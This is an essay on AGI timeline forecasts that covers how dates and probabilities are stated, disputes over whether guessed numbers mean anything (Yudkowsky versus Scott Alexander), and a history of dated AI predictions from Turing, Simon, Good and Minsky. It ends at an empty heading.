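# AI timeline estimates and the charge that their numbers are made up

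## What an AI timeline is and why its numbers are disputed

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach that level, or some other stated level, given as a single date or a set of probabilities over many dates. Researchers have published such estimates since the 1950s. Heads of AI companies, forecasting websites and small research groups now do so too, and some revise their figures several times a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, describes a large shift towards earlier dates over the past five years in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power.

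A government that expects AGI in 2028 has reason to act differently from one that expects it in 2060, so timeline estimates matter even to people who will never examine how they were produced. Critics object that forecasters often produce these estimates with little method.

### How forecasters state a date

The simplest timeline is a single year, but company heads tend to prefer a short range. According to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and, by October, in 2028 or 2029. A range like this is easy to remember, but it doesn't show how sure the speaker is that the true date falls inside it.

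A probability distribution supplies what the range leaves out. Here is an invented one, from an imaginary forecaster writing at the end of 2026:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2031 | 30% |
| 2036 | 50% |
| 2050 | 75% |
| 2090 | 90% |

This timeline gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within two years, a 30% chance by the end of 2031, and a 50% chance by the end of 2036. It leaves a 25% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2050, including a 10% chance that it will arrive after 2090 or never.

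This forecaster's median date is 2036, which means they see a 50% chance of arrival by then. Forecasters usually quote the median because an average date makes no sense if there is some chance that arrival never happens. But the median may not be the most likely year. In the table, the years 2029 to 2031 have a total of 20 percentage points, almost seven a year, while the next five years have four a year. The same forecaster could honestly give 2030 as the most likely single year and 2036 as the median, and a newspaper could report either one.

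The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* that the group built the scenario around the year it thought AI was most likely to automate coding. Many readers took the title for the group's central estimate, but its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, later pointed out that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published".

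Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, provides an example of a real distribution. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave AGI on average a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. A headline reading "AGI by 2033" would omit the 50% chance they gave to AGI not arriving by then.

### What has to arrive

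All of these figures depend on what counts as AGI, and people define it differently. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no one-sentence definition. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote both and conclude that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly serve the financial interests of whoever offers them. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises the usual definitions for picking out whatever abilities are measurable and saleable, leaving out others such as empathy, and calling the result general.

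The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues draw attention to this 69-year gap. It is hard to read as a considered belief about technology, because jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job. They add that even with the definition held fixed, the way a question is framed can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

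One remedy is to forecast a specific milestone instead of "AGI". Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, wanted every prediction stated so that observation could contradict it. They cited a forecast of an "Omega point" in 2040, which a reader cannot check without first working out what would count as one. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a much more definite milestone, an "Automated Coder", which exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the update. A system could meet this description and still be poor at law or medicine, so the median is not a date for AGI.

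Metaculus instead defines AGI by four conditions. The objection is that a system without general intelligence might satisfy all four, in which case the forecast would be about the conditions and not AGI. This trade-off seems unavoidable, because milestones that are easier to check tend to be further from what people meant to ask about. Even perfect agreement on definitions would not end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

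### Three complaints that go by one name

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* is a post by a Finnish contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence. The post, which has a clarification dated January 2026, argues that people who announce short timelines offer stories, or models built for the occasion. The contributor compares these models to the spreadsheets behind a city railway project, in which supporters and opponents each adjust how many drivers will switch to the train until the total favours their side. Even after invented inputs are run through a model, the contributor writes, "the numbers are still made-up". In the discussion below the post, the contributor adds that people who treat today's progress as a sign of AGI rely mostly on "intuition and guesses". Some sceptics go further and call every AGI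 forecast a guess, including their own.

Someone who says the numbers are made up may mean that nobody derived them from data, that nothing can test them before the date arrives, or that earlier predictions like them were wrong. These are separate complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

The charge that nobody derived the number from data is plainly true of some timelines. A researcher who names a year over dinner usually hasn't calculated it. The charge is less true of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which starts from an outside evaluator's estimate of how much AI has sped up research at the company Anthropic. Many forecasts fall between these two, using an explicit formula with several inputs that somebody had to judge. The railway comparison is most damaging to these forecasts, because the formula can make those judgements look like findings.

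Low numbers are open to the same complaint. In *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, Bouchard (2025) puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. Bouchard argues mainly that general intelligence requires quick and efficient learning, which current systems lack and will not gain by being made larger. This is a reason to expect a late date, but choosing one in a thousand rather than one in fifty takes the kind of judgement that sceptics object to in others.

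**An AGI timeline forecast can't be tested before its date arrives.** A weather forecaster can look back over hundreds of days given a 70% chance of rain and count how many were wet. If about seven in ten were, the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. AGI will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts, which any such count would need, among the field's main weaknesses. Even the outcome would settle little, since a forecaster who gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 would not be proved wrong whether or not it arrived by then. Conditions make some forecasts even harder to test. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so a slowdown would leave their forecast neither right nor wrong.

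A forecast can be checked early if it also predicts what AI will do next year. Kokotajlo conceded in late 2025 that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and moved his estimate to around 2030, then moved his coding date earlier again within months. Revising an estimate when the evidence changes at least ties it to evidence, although readers may find the revisions unsettling and it may not be the right evidence.

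**Earlier predictions of AGI were wrong.** Some of the researchers who founded the field in 1956 expected machines with human-like thought within a couple of decades. Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 dated predictions and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from past ones that had failed. Arguing from this record relies on a reference class, a set of past cases used to judge a new one. The method is sound, but the result depends on which class the forecaster chooses. If AGI is grouped with earlier predictions of its arrival, its prospects look poor. The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead grouped it with computing technologies, whose speed and capacity had grown exponentially for decades, which made its prospects look excellent.

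Until AGI exists, every prediction of its arrival that has fallen due must be false, however good the later ones are. These failures are strong evidence against confidence, but much weaker evidence against the claim that AGI is near now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored more recent forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most, including Todd's own, had predicted too little. Leaders of AI companies were the main exception, and they predicted slightly too much. These were short-range forecasts about particular abilities, so the results cannot vindicate anybody's date for AGI, but they do show that forecasters do not always expect too much.

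### Unsupported is not the same as false

An estimate of when AGI will arrive can turn out to be correct even if the forecaster had no basis for it. If someone picked 2031 by throwing a dart at a calendar, AGI might still arrive that year. Showing that a number is a guess therefore removes a reason to believe it but doesn't provide a reason to believe the opposite. A sceptic who goes on to conclude that AGI is far off needs separate reasons for that claim.

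Support also comes in degrees. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, which is odds of one to four. A new result then appears that is twice as probable if AGI is coming by 2030 as it is if AGI is not. The odds double to two to four, and the probability rises to about 33%. The result supports the early date, but that date is still more likely to be wrong than right.

Much of the disagreement under the Finnish contributor's post comes from two meanings of "evidence". One commenter objected that standard tests of AI, and measurements of how long a task it can complete, "are evidence even if they aren't necessarily strong". The contributor replied that evidence, for policy, means high-quality studies that other studies corroborate. The commenter meant anything that should shift a belief, while the contributor meant what is enough to justify public action, and a measurement can easily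 meet the first standard but not the second. The commenter then pointed out that leaving policy alone is also a decision made under uncertainty, and the contributor answered that the same money could go to causes with better evidence behind them. By then they were arguing about what to do, which no timeline could have settled.

The contributor has a stronger point about what the post calls evidence mismatch, which is using a finding about one thing to support a claim about another. The finding gives weaker support the more the thing measured differs from the thing forecast. For example, progress on programming tasks that a computer can grade automatically carries over only partly to work that is harder to grade. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports this point with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI managed much shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts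 had projected.

### Yudkowsky, critic and target

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been both a critic and a target in this dispute. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with its president, Nate Soares. He has attacked other people's dated forecasts, especially those based on the brain's computing power, and his institute's researchers assembled the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala judged poor. The Finnish contributor, in turn, calls the book narrative without evidence. Bouchard objects that Yudkowsky has no technical expertise in deep learning, the training of large neural networks used in current AI, and reports that two reviewers, Will MacAskill and Clara Collier, thought the book's argument had changed too little in response to a decade of progress in the field.

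### The spread in late 2026

Informed estimates now differ widely. In October 2026, Hassabis gave 2028 or 2029 as the date for AGI. A month later, Lifland and colleagues thought AI able to replace human AI researchers would likely arrive during 2027. Bouchard has put the chance of AGI within a decade at much less than 0.01%.

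## Whether a guess should be given as a number

Some AGI timelines begin as a feeling that AGI is fairly near or fairly far off, which the forecaster turns into a year or a percentage because somebody asks for one. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that turning a feeling into a number often makes matters worse, while the blogger Scott Alexander has argued that even an invented number tends to be better than none. Neither was writing about AI timelines at the time, but their disagreement bears on how much guessed numbers should count against a timeline.

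### Yudkowsky's objection to invented probabilities

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky accepts that the laws of probability apply to all reasoning under uncertainty, but doubts that people reason better when they invent a number and apply those laws to it. A fielder running for a ball does not work out a probability for each patch of grass, and would probably miss more catches by trying. Brains can handle uncertainty without words or numbers, and Yudkowsky thinks a person with only a gut feeling should probably leave it as a feeling.

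His rule is "Numbers should come from numbers." A probability should come from a numerical procedure, such as counting how often similar events have happened, and not from a feeling. Someone may attach "one in a thousand" to a feeling, but they shouldn't expect the events they describe that way to happen about once in a thousand times, because people are not that well calibrated.

The essay's main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that was about to start running. Physicists had published papers showing, with several arguments, that it could not destroy the world. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks replied that the papers might contain an error or rest on a theory that later physicists would reject, and that in either case nobody could say what the machine would do. Yudkowsky did not object to this reasoning. But the speaker then gave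 a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 that the papers were wrong and, if they were, a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 that the machine would destroy the world.

The speaker did not count or measure anything to get either figure. Multiplying the two gives at least one chance in a million, which is equivalent on average to about 6,700 deaths, given the roughly 6.7 billion people alive in 2008. That result still looks like a quantity a committee could weigh against the value of the experiment.

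Yudkowsky lists three harms from the numbers. They make shaky reasoning seem more authoritative than it is. They also focus attention on one machine, so people overlook what would happen if they applied the same rule to every experiment whose safety argument might contain a mistake. Finally, they make it seem that a new physics paper could lower the probabilities and change the decision, although no paper can rule out that the papers are wrong. He would rather people debate the general rule, because that prompts them to remember past cases and think about how often such things happen.

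The first harm applies directly to AGI dates, and the third applies in a slightly different form. If a forecaster would have said "30% by 2031" no matter what the latest AI systems could do, the figure only looks like a response to evidence.

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky concedes that any numerical basis is likely to be better than a vague feeling, because "humans are terrible statisticians". His objection is therefore much weaker against a forecast that starts from a measured growth rate, though he gives no rule for deciding how much measurement is enough.

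He also admits to an inconsistency. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did. But he did not believe he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong about only one. So he felt that the risk was below one in a million, though his estimate of his own reliability implied it was higher. He did not resolve the contradiction, because he thought changing one belief just to fit the other would be like scribbling on two maps until they agree. That is a fair reason for not rushing to a fix, but he could state the problem so exactly only because he had used numbers.

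### What the number adds to the feeling

A more basic doubt is whether an event that happens at most once can have a probability. The objection is that probabilities normally describe outcomes from a well-behaved distribution, such as repeated draws from a bag whose contents are known, and a single event has no such distribution. Alexander discusses this objection in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), using examples such as a landing on Mars before 2050.

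The usual answer is that a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, and that their choices between bets can reveal it. Suppose someone can choose between winning $10,000 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 and winning $10,000 if they draw a red ball from a bag of 100. If they prefer the AGI bet when 30 of the balls are red, but prefer the bag when 50 are red, their probability for AGI by that date is between 30% and 50%, even if they have never stated it.

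People whose choices don't fit any set of probabilities can lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2035, and $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. They spend $120 and get back $100 either way. Philosophers call such a combination of bets a Dutch book. Yudkowsky accepts the argument but says it doesn't oblige anyone to invent numbers. Beliefs can be consistent and still be wrong, and he thinks accuracy matters more than consistency.

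In one online debate about probability, an objector argued that stating a number adds nothing, because people either turn a feeling into a figure by some arbitrary route, as a manner of speaking, or do a calculation unrelated to how they formed the belief. Another participant thought numbers could still convey more than words, and the objector then gave an example that supported this. One person says a project will probably fail, a colleague asks whether that means 90%, and the first says it is more like 80%, which tells the colleague more than "probably" did. The objector accepted this but still held that nobody should use such figures in a calculation.

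Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the same point. He guessed that the conference speaker would have given the same probabilities no matter which physics papers had been published, and he gave this guess a 75% chance of being right. One reader thought the figure was a joke but still found it useful, because the prose had led them to assume Yudkowsky was more certain.

But a number can also suggest more research than the forecaster has done. If a friend says that a computer has a 5% chance of breaking down each month, the listener may suppose that the figure comes from a manual, whereas "a fairly small chance" would show that the friend hasn't looked into it. A forecaster can prevent this mistake by calling the number a guess, and can also help by saying how easily it would change. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035 after very little thought might change that estimate a lot after reading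 one good paper, while someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will hardly change theirs after seeing three heads in a row.

### A calculation with one guessed input

Alexander has defended made-up statistics on the grounds that unaided intuition can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. His main example is a standard problem about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of women without the disease. Most doctors say that a woman who tests positive has about an 80% chance of having cancer.

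In a group of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 who don't have cancer, about 950 also test positive. That makes about 1,030 positive tests, so a woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, roughly a tenth of the intuitive answer.

Now suppose a doctor remembers how accurate the test is but has forgotten how common the disease is, and guesses 2%. In this doctor's calculation, 200 women have cancer and 160 of them test positive, along with about 941 of the other 9,800. The answer comes out at 14.5%, nearly double the true figure but much closer to it than 80%. Other guesses give these results:

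| Guess at how common the cancer is | Calculated chance of cancer after a positive test |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% (correct) | 7.8% |
| 2% | 14.5% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 32% | 80% |

The doctor would have to overstate the frequency of the disease about thirtyfold to do as badly as intuition. Alexander makes the more cautious claim that a guess within a factor of ten will be more accurate than a gut feeling, and the table mostly supports him. The exception is the top row, where a guess ten times too low gives an answer almost ten times too low. That answer is about as wrong in proportion as the intuitive 80%, and it could lead the doctor to send home a woman who needs further tests.

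An AGI forecaster working from bare judgement is in a much worse position than this doctor. The doctor guesses one input and takes the other two from studies, while the forecaster has no measured inputs. The doctor's formula is also a theorem, so correct inputs guarantee a correct answer. The forecaster has no theorem for deriving an arrival date from facts about AI, and has to guess which quantities matter as well as how large they are. The doctor example is persuasive because we can calculate the right answer and see that intuition misses it, but we can't check intuitions about AGI dates this way.

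Errors also grow when several inputs are guesses. If the doctor overestimates the frequency of the disease by a factor of three, at 3%, and underestimates the false-alarm rate by the same factor, at 3.2%, the calculation gives 44%, more than five times the correct figure. Errors can also cancel out, but a forecaster can't know that they will.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander describes such a case. He attributes the error in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast mainly to one input, the speed at which algorithms improve, which Cotra had said she researched least. He finds this encouraging, because correcting that input would have brought the forecast close to present estimates. But present estimates are forecasts too, so agreement with them doesn't yet show that the corrected forecast would have been accurate.

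Alexander also makes a more modest claim that does carry over from medicine. He recommends made-up models as a second opinion, because a calculation lacks common sense but leads to different mistakes than intuition does. He doesn't want the calculation to be final. He warns that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake can lead a person to give everything they own to a cult, a mistake that intuition is good at avoiding.

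One reader replied that anyone who makes up numbers has a duty to run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see which ones most affect the answer. This matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. If a government will act only when AGI is more likely than not within ten years, a slight change to one guessed input may raise the estimate from 49% to 51% and reverse the policy. Another reader suggested an easier version, which is to make up the numbers more than once and distrust the result if it changes much.

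### Multiplying guesses

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay defended the collider speaker's method, though not necessarily the figures. People have separate feelings about how likely it is that the safety papers are wrong, that the machine would destroy the world if they were, and that it will destroy the world. The third should equal the product of the first two, but people are poor at multiplying feelings and will usually make it too large. One commenter concluded that it is better to invent the inputs and do the arithmetic than to invent the answer. Another advised making up a number and revising it as soon as it doesn't fit well with the others.

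An invented example shows how this would work for AGI. Someone feels that AGI by 2032 is about as likely as not. Asked what it would take, they name four conditions, and they judge the probability of each one on the assumption that those before it hold:

- companies keep raising their spending on computing (80%);
- larger models keep getting better (70%);
- researchers solve whatever remains, such as learning from a few examples (60%);
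- no government or company imposes a long delay (80%).

The product is about 27%, roughly half the forecaster's first estimate. The forecaster had not noticed that the two beliefs conflicted before putting numbers on them.

But the arithmetic doesn't show which figure to change. The forecaster may have been too optimistic about 2032, or may have left out other routes to AGI, such as a new method that needs far less computing and would work even if spending stopped growing. Yudkowsky calls the second kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A person splits an outcome into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a small number, without allowing for other routes or for success at one step making the next more likely. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accuses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of this for putting the risk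 of an AI catastrophe at about 5%. Breaking a guess into parts therefore exposes some errors but introduces others, and a forecaster who wants a lower answer can always get one by adding another step.

### Numbers as badges

Yudkowsky later complained as much about how people use the numbers as about where they come from. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread on X in which he recalls spending two decades telling people to stop trading "insane made-up 'AI timelines'" at parties. They then began trading "p(doom)" instead, each person's probability that AI will end in catastrophe. He thinks this number has the social role of "some sort of weird astrological sign", a marker of identity that makes it harder to think calmly about the underlying facts.

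Yudkowsky made the comparison with timelines in late December 2025, in the discussion of his post accusing Open Philanthropy (OpenPhil), a large charitable funder, of basing its grants on badly reasoned timelines. A reader objected that Yudkowsky had implied dates of his own, partly through a public bet. He answered that he had been telling people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs" for as long as the practice had existed, and that made-up numbers for p(doom) had now replaced them.

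Apart from manners at parties, the thread on X gives three reasons not to put a number on a guess. Most people have had no training in calibration, so they can't give a meaningful number. Forcing an intuition into a number may damage the intuition. And people who give the same number may have quite different views of how the world works.

Two people can give the same AGI date for different reasons and think they agree, which is a serious problem. Suppose both say 2033, one because they expect larger versions of today's models to be enough, the other because they expect somebody to invent a different method. If larger models stopped improving next year, the first would have to choose a later date, while the second might not change theirs at all. A commenter compared them to two people who each report an average of seven from sets of numbers that do not overlap.

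Other commenters wanted to keep the numbers and use them better. One recommended ranges over both single figures and words like "probably", which people use to mean different things. Another said it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate of the risk, and saw more reason to discuss timelines, since more decisions depend on them. But Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer a p(doom), saying that asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are.

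Owen Cotton-Barratt defended Open Philanthropy in a similar way when Yudkowsky attacked it. He did not agree with everything in the reports its staff published, but he thought it valuable that they had explained their reasoning in enough detail for others to dispute. This is a good argument for publishing a model with its inputs, as Cotra did, but a weak one for publishing only a date, which gives critics no reasoning to dispute.

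### Uncertainty in both directions

A critic who persuades a forecaster to withdraw a number still has to decide what to expect instead. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, Alexander describes a common mistake in making that decision. He calls it the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, that catastrophe is one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead. Alexander says people made the same mistake about timelines for years, treating their ignorance of when AGI would come as a reason to think it was far away. He observes that when people have no idea when something will happen, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'".

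A critic of a timeline forecast may want to show that nobody need worry yet, but making the forecaster less confident can raise her estimate of the chance that AGI arrives early. Suppose she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2050, an 80% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2070, and a 10% chance of arriving later or never. The critic convinces her that her method is unreliable, and she cuts the middle figure to 50%. She then has to add 30 percentage points to the other two figures. If she divides them equally, the chance of AGI before 2050 rises from 10% to 25%.

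If a very early forecast is overconfident, correcting it will mostly move probability to later years. At the end of 2026, for example, a forecaster whose median is 2028 has only about two years before that median and an unlimited number after it. The argument that uncertainty makes earlier dates more plausible as well as later ones, which Alexander credits to Yudkowsky, was a good answer to people who felt sure in 2020 that AGI was decades off. It is a much weaker defense of a forecast of 2027 or 2028.

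A forecaster can't derive a probability from ignorance alone. Alexander suggests 50% for a statement one knows nothing about. Applied to dates, this would give a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 and also a 50% chance by 2060, leaving no chance of its arriving in the 25 years between. He raises a similar difficulty against anyone who lists a hundred possible outcomes and gives each of them 1%, since the answer then depends on how that person divided up the possibilities. Even a forecaster who claims to know nothing must therefore judge how to spread the probability over the years.

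## Dated predictions since 1950 and what became of them

Anyone can check a dated prediction once the date has passed, whatever the forecaster based it on. The best-known predictions about AI are now decades overdue, and most of them come from a few researchers. Later writers quoting these predictions have often left out the conditions attached to them, and a journalist may have invented the most famous one.

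### Turing's estimate for 2000

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, a computer with storage for about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century, educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

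The computer then running at Manchester stored about 165,000 binary digits, so Turing's billion was roughly 6,000 times as much. Later in the paper he estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, could write about a billion in fifty years. The arithmetic is sound, but the billion was his own judgement of how much storage the imitation game would need.

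By 2000 an ordinary home computer had more storage than Turing had said was needed, but the programs were late. At a 2014 contest in London, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges, which meets Turing's figure but mostly shows how low the figure was. In a stricter test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025, interrogators talked to a person and a language model for five minutes. When the model was GPT-4.5, they picked it as the human 73% of the time. On that evidence, Turing's date was about 25 years too early.

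Turing called his estimates conjectures, and few later forecasters have labelled their numbers so plainly. He argued that conjectures suggest useful lines of research and do no harm if readers can tell them from proved facts.

### Simon in 1957 and 1960

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a talk he had written with the computer scientist Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from it, including four predictions for the next ten years.

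| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Computers have done so since, but not by 1967 |
| A computer will write music that critics credit with considerable aesthetic value | Hard to score, because critics have no agreed standard |
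| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs, or of statements about programs | Psychologists borrowed many ideas from computing, but most theories did not take this form |

Simon based these predictions on a few working programs and on his impression of how fast research was moving. One program could tell the letter O from A, and another, which Simon and Newell had helped to write, proved theorems. Others played a fair game of checkers or composed music in the style of Palestrina. Simon warned his audience that such programs were "still very few". He had no measurement of how quickly they were improving, so he chose the ten-year figure by judgement alone.

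Herbert Simon never conceded that his four predictions had failed. In an email exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons. Unless getting the direction right is enough, this is hard to accept, because the only clear success among the four came thirty years late.

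In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), whose review for Open Philanthropy traced early predictions to their sources, points out that Simon went on to describe the jobs people would still have. Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which people keep the work where machines outperform them least. His examples included operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. He thought people would be only somewhat less involved in the daily work of organisations.

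That forecast for 1980 is much more modest than the famous sentence. But comparative advantage applies even when one side is better at everything, so Simon may still have meant "any work" literally, in which case he was badly wrong.

### Why early optimism seemed reasonable

The field took its name from a 1956 summer conference at Dartmouth College, whose organisers had proposed to make rapid progress on language, abstraction and creativity. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, conclude that the proposal was wildly inaccurate but would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The organisers had a record of building simple models of complicated problems and turning those models into useful machines. Computers were already doing mathematics that only very able people could do, and nobody had much reason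 to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be far harder.

One weakness in these predictions could be seen even then. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the period, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such machines to think was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

Chess also misled some early researchers, who believed, according to histories that Muehlhauser consulted, that a program which played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue's win finally fulfilled Simon's prediction, but the program could do nothing except play chess.

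### Good's moving date

The mathematician I. J. Good published a series of estimates that changed over a decade. In a December 1958 lecture, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives a central date of about 1978 and a range from 1972 to 1988. His estimate assumed that somebody would build one within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

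Good saw the enormous number of neurons in the human cortex as a reason to doubt an early date. In favour of one, he expected electronic parts to become cheap and perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and he thought engineers could search for good designs less wastefully than evolution had. These reasons make an artificial brain seem possible, but his figure of twenty years doesn't follow from them.

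Good kept to 1978 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He argued that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, but one with the intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate that machine and ask it to design a better one, which would set off an explosive development in science. He estimated the cost at $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, based on the ten billion neurons in the cortex, and admitted that his expectations might be wrong.

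| Year of estimate | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1978, between 1972 and 1988 |
| 1962 | A machine able to design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not before 2001 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

The third estimate comes from Good's most influential essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964), which defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. By then he estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars a neuron. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades.

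Between 1962 and 1970, Good's central date became sixteen years later, a delay of two years for every year that passed. He was partly describing different machines, and it was reasonable to choose a later date after eight years without the progress he had hoped for. But every version was too early, including the last range, which ended in 2004. He also never gave a probability that the true date would fall inside his ranges, so nobody can tell how overconfident he was.

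Good was much more accurate about method than about timing. He expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from rewards and punishments, which is closer to current AI than most of what his contemporaries were building.

### Minsky, McCarthy and the Life quotation

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 then, and he died in 2016, before it happened. His statement wasn't false, because he said "may," but for the same reason it predicted very little.

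He was bolder in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He cited machines that could already play games, learn to play them, and handle some mathematics and ordinary language. If a generation is about thirty years, the deadline was around 1997, and the prediction failed.

The most often repeated quotation is much more extreme. In November 1970, Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then reach genius level within months. Darrach added that other researchers thought Minsky a little hopeful and said they needed fifteen years.

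Minsky denied saying it. Two histories of AI that Muehlhauser cites report that Minsky objected strongly when the article appeared and wrote a rebuttal. In a later interview, he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He said the robot was out of action throughout Darrach's visit, while the team changed computers, yet Darrach described it hurrying from office to office.

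The article has other errors that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name as "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

The quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed. He objected in 1970, before the forecast could have failed and given him a motive to disown it, and his account fits what Raphael said about the article. The quotation is also much more extreme than what Minsky had published three years earlier. Writers still rely on the article, including Armstrong and colleagues, whose paper on assessing predictions cites it as its example of a claim that AI was just around the corner.

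Minsky later said that his real view in those years matched that of John McCarthy, who had helped organise the Dartmouth conference. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. He said it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and he thought it would take five to 500 years.

Counted from 1977, the range of five to 500 years runs from 1982 to 2477, so it will probably turn out to be right, but it is too wide for a government to plan around. The remark is more useful for explaining why McCarthy wouldn't choose a date. He thought AI still needed new ideas, and nobody knows how to predict when those will come. He may have learned this from experience, because the roboticist Hans Moravec reported that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Muehlhauser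 found no record of the five-to-500-year remark before 1977, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious in his early years than he was.

### How much hype there was

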